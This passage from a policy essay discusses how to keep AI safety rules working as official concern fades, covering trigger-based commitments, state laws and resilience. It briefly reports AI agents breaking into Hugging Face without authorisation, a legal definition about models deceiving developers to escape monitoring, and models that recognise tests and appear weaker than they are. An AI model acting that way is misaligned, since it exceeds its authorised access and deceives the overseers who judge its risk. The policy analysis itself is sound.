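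The climate fight suggests that it also helps if politicians from both parties give the warning, and some Republicans may be open to that. All three states with safety laws have Democratic governors, but Varona (2026) reported in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* that the Illinois House passed its bill unanimously. In Florida, Byron Donalds, then the leading Republican candidate for governor, said he disagreed with Trump about overriding state laws.

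### Commitments that don't wait for the mood

Another way to plan for fading concern is to agree now on what will happen later. A trigger-based commitment specifies a capability or incident and the action that must follow it. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened the safeguards on a new model under a policy of this kind that it had published in 2023. The policy still applied even though officials had lost interest in the meantime.

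A company can abandon its own policy, so California and New York have made such policies partly binding. Large developers must define the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the state can fine a developer that does not follow its policy. But the developer chooses the thresholds, and if a model was about to cross one, the developer could change it. It would then have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

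Incidents are hard to use as triggers because legislators have to define them in advance. California's law was written to detect such incidents and was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the event that did most to revive the alarm. Yet it is unclear whether the break-in was a "critical safety incident" under the law. Most of the definition requires death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute each of those conditions. Before passing the bill, legislators had also narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

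A better trigger would also cover near misses, such as any case where an agent enters a computer system without its developer's authorisation. It would specify who decides whether this has happened, since a company has reasons to overlook it. The action it triggers should be modest enough for people to tolerate, such as an outside investigation within two weeks and no wider release of the model until the investigation ends. Triggers based on capability have a further problem, because a model that recognises a test might appear to be below a threshold it has already crossed.

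A legislature that changes its mind can undo any trigger it has set. In 2011 Congress passed automatic spending cuts that would begin if a committee failed to agree on savings. The committee failed, the cuts began in 2013, and Congress then relaxed them in a series of deals. Still, the trigger made the cuts the default, so opponents had to assemble a majority to stop them. With a similar trigger for AI, those who wanted to ignore an incident would have to act to stop the response.

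### The case for letting concern fade

Worry about AI is sometimes mistaken and a lack of worry justified, though the discussion so far assumes the opposite. In the 1970s, machines were so weak that people had good reason to think less about a takeover. Strict laws on robots passed in 1965 would have burdened researchers for decades without making anyone safer.

Kapoor and Narayanan give a more recent example. The American government once treated encryption software as a danger, controlled its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later removed most of these restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. If Congress had made the controls hard to repeal when officials were most afraid of criminals using secret messages, people's bank accounts would have been less secure.

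They are wary of what they call extraordinary interventions, which restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies for what others might do with their products, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. A ban on releasing powerful models could do all three. They also doubt a ban would work for long, because rivals can match the leading models within months and anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it.

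One way to plan is to build resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. For hacking, this means helping schools, hospitals and power companies find and fix their weaknesses with the same AI tools that attackers use. For biological weapons, it means checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Kapoor and Narayanan made the case for resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a similar one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

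Planners who can't count on lasting official concern can still pursue resilience, because officials don't need to believe in AI risk to fund it. Better computer security helps a hospital whether the attacker is an AI agent or a person. In June 2026, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis jointly asked Congress to require screening of DNA orders, and a legislator who dismisses the idea of superintelligence could still vote for that.

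But governments have been slow to invest in resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan admit this, and blame the number of agencies, companies and local bodies that have to cooperate. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. Resilience is also a poor answer to the worst case, a permanent loss of control, because by definition a society does not recover from it. If that is a serious possibility, some precautions have to come before the harm.

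When concern peaks, how far officials should commit to a rule therefore depends on how much harm it would do if the fear turned out to be exaggerated. Incident reports, audits and whistleblower protections are easy to maintain when concern is low, and they produce evidence that officials can use to judge whether it should be low. A permanent ban on large models would do a lot of harm if the danger were small, so legislators who want one should give it an expiry date or a test for lifting it. California's law takes a step in this direction by requiring a state department to review the law's main definitions every year. Scott Kupor's worry that fixed rules will become obsolete is a stronger argument for such reviews than for having no rules.

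The same caution applies when concern is low. A three-year ban on state laws, passed in a year when Congress is thinking about growth, would hold policy to that year's priorities even if a break-in like the one at Hugging Face happened in the first month.
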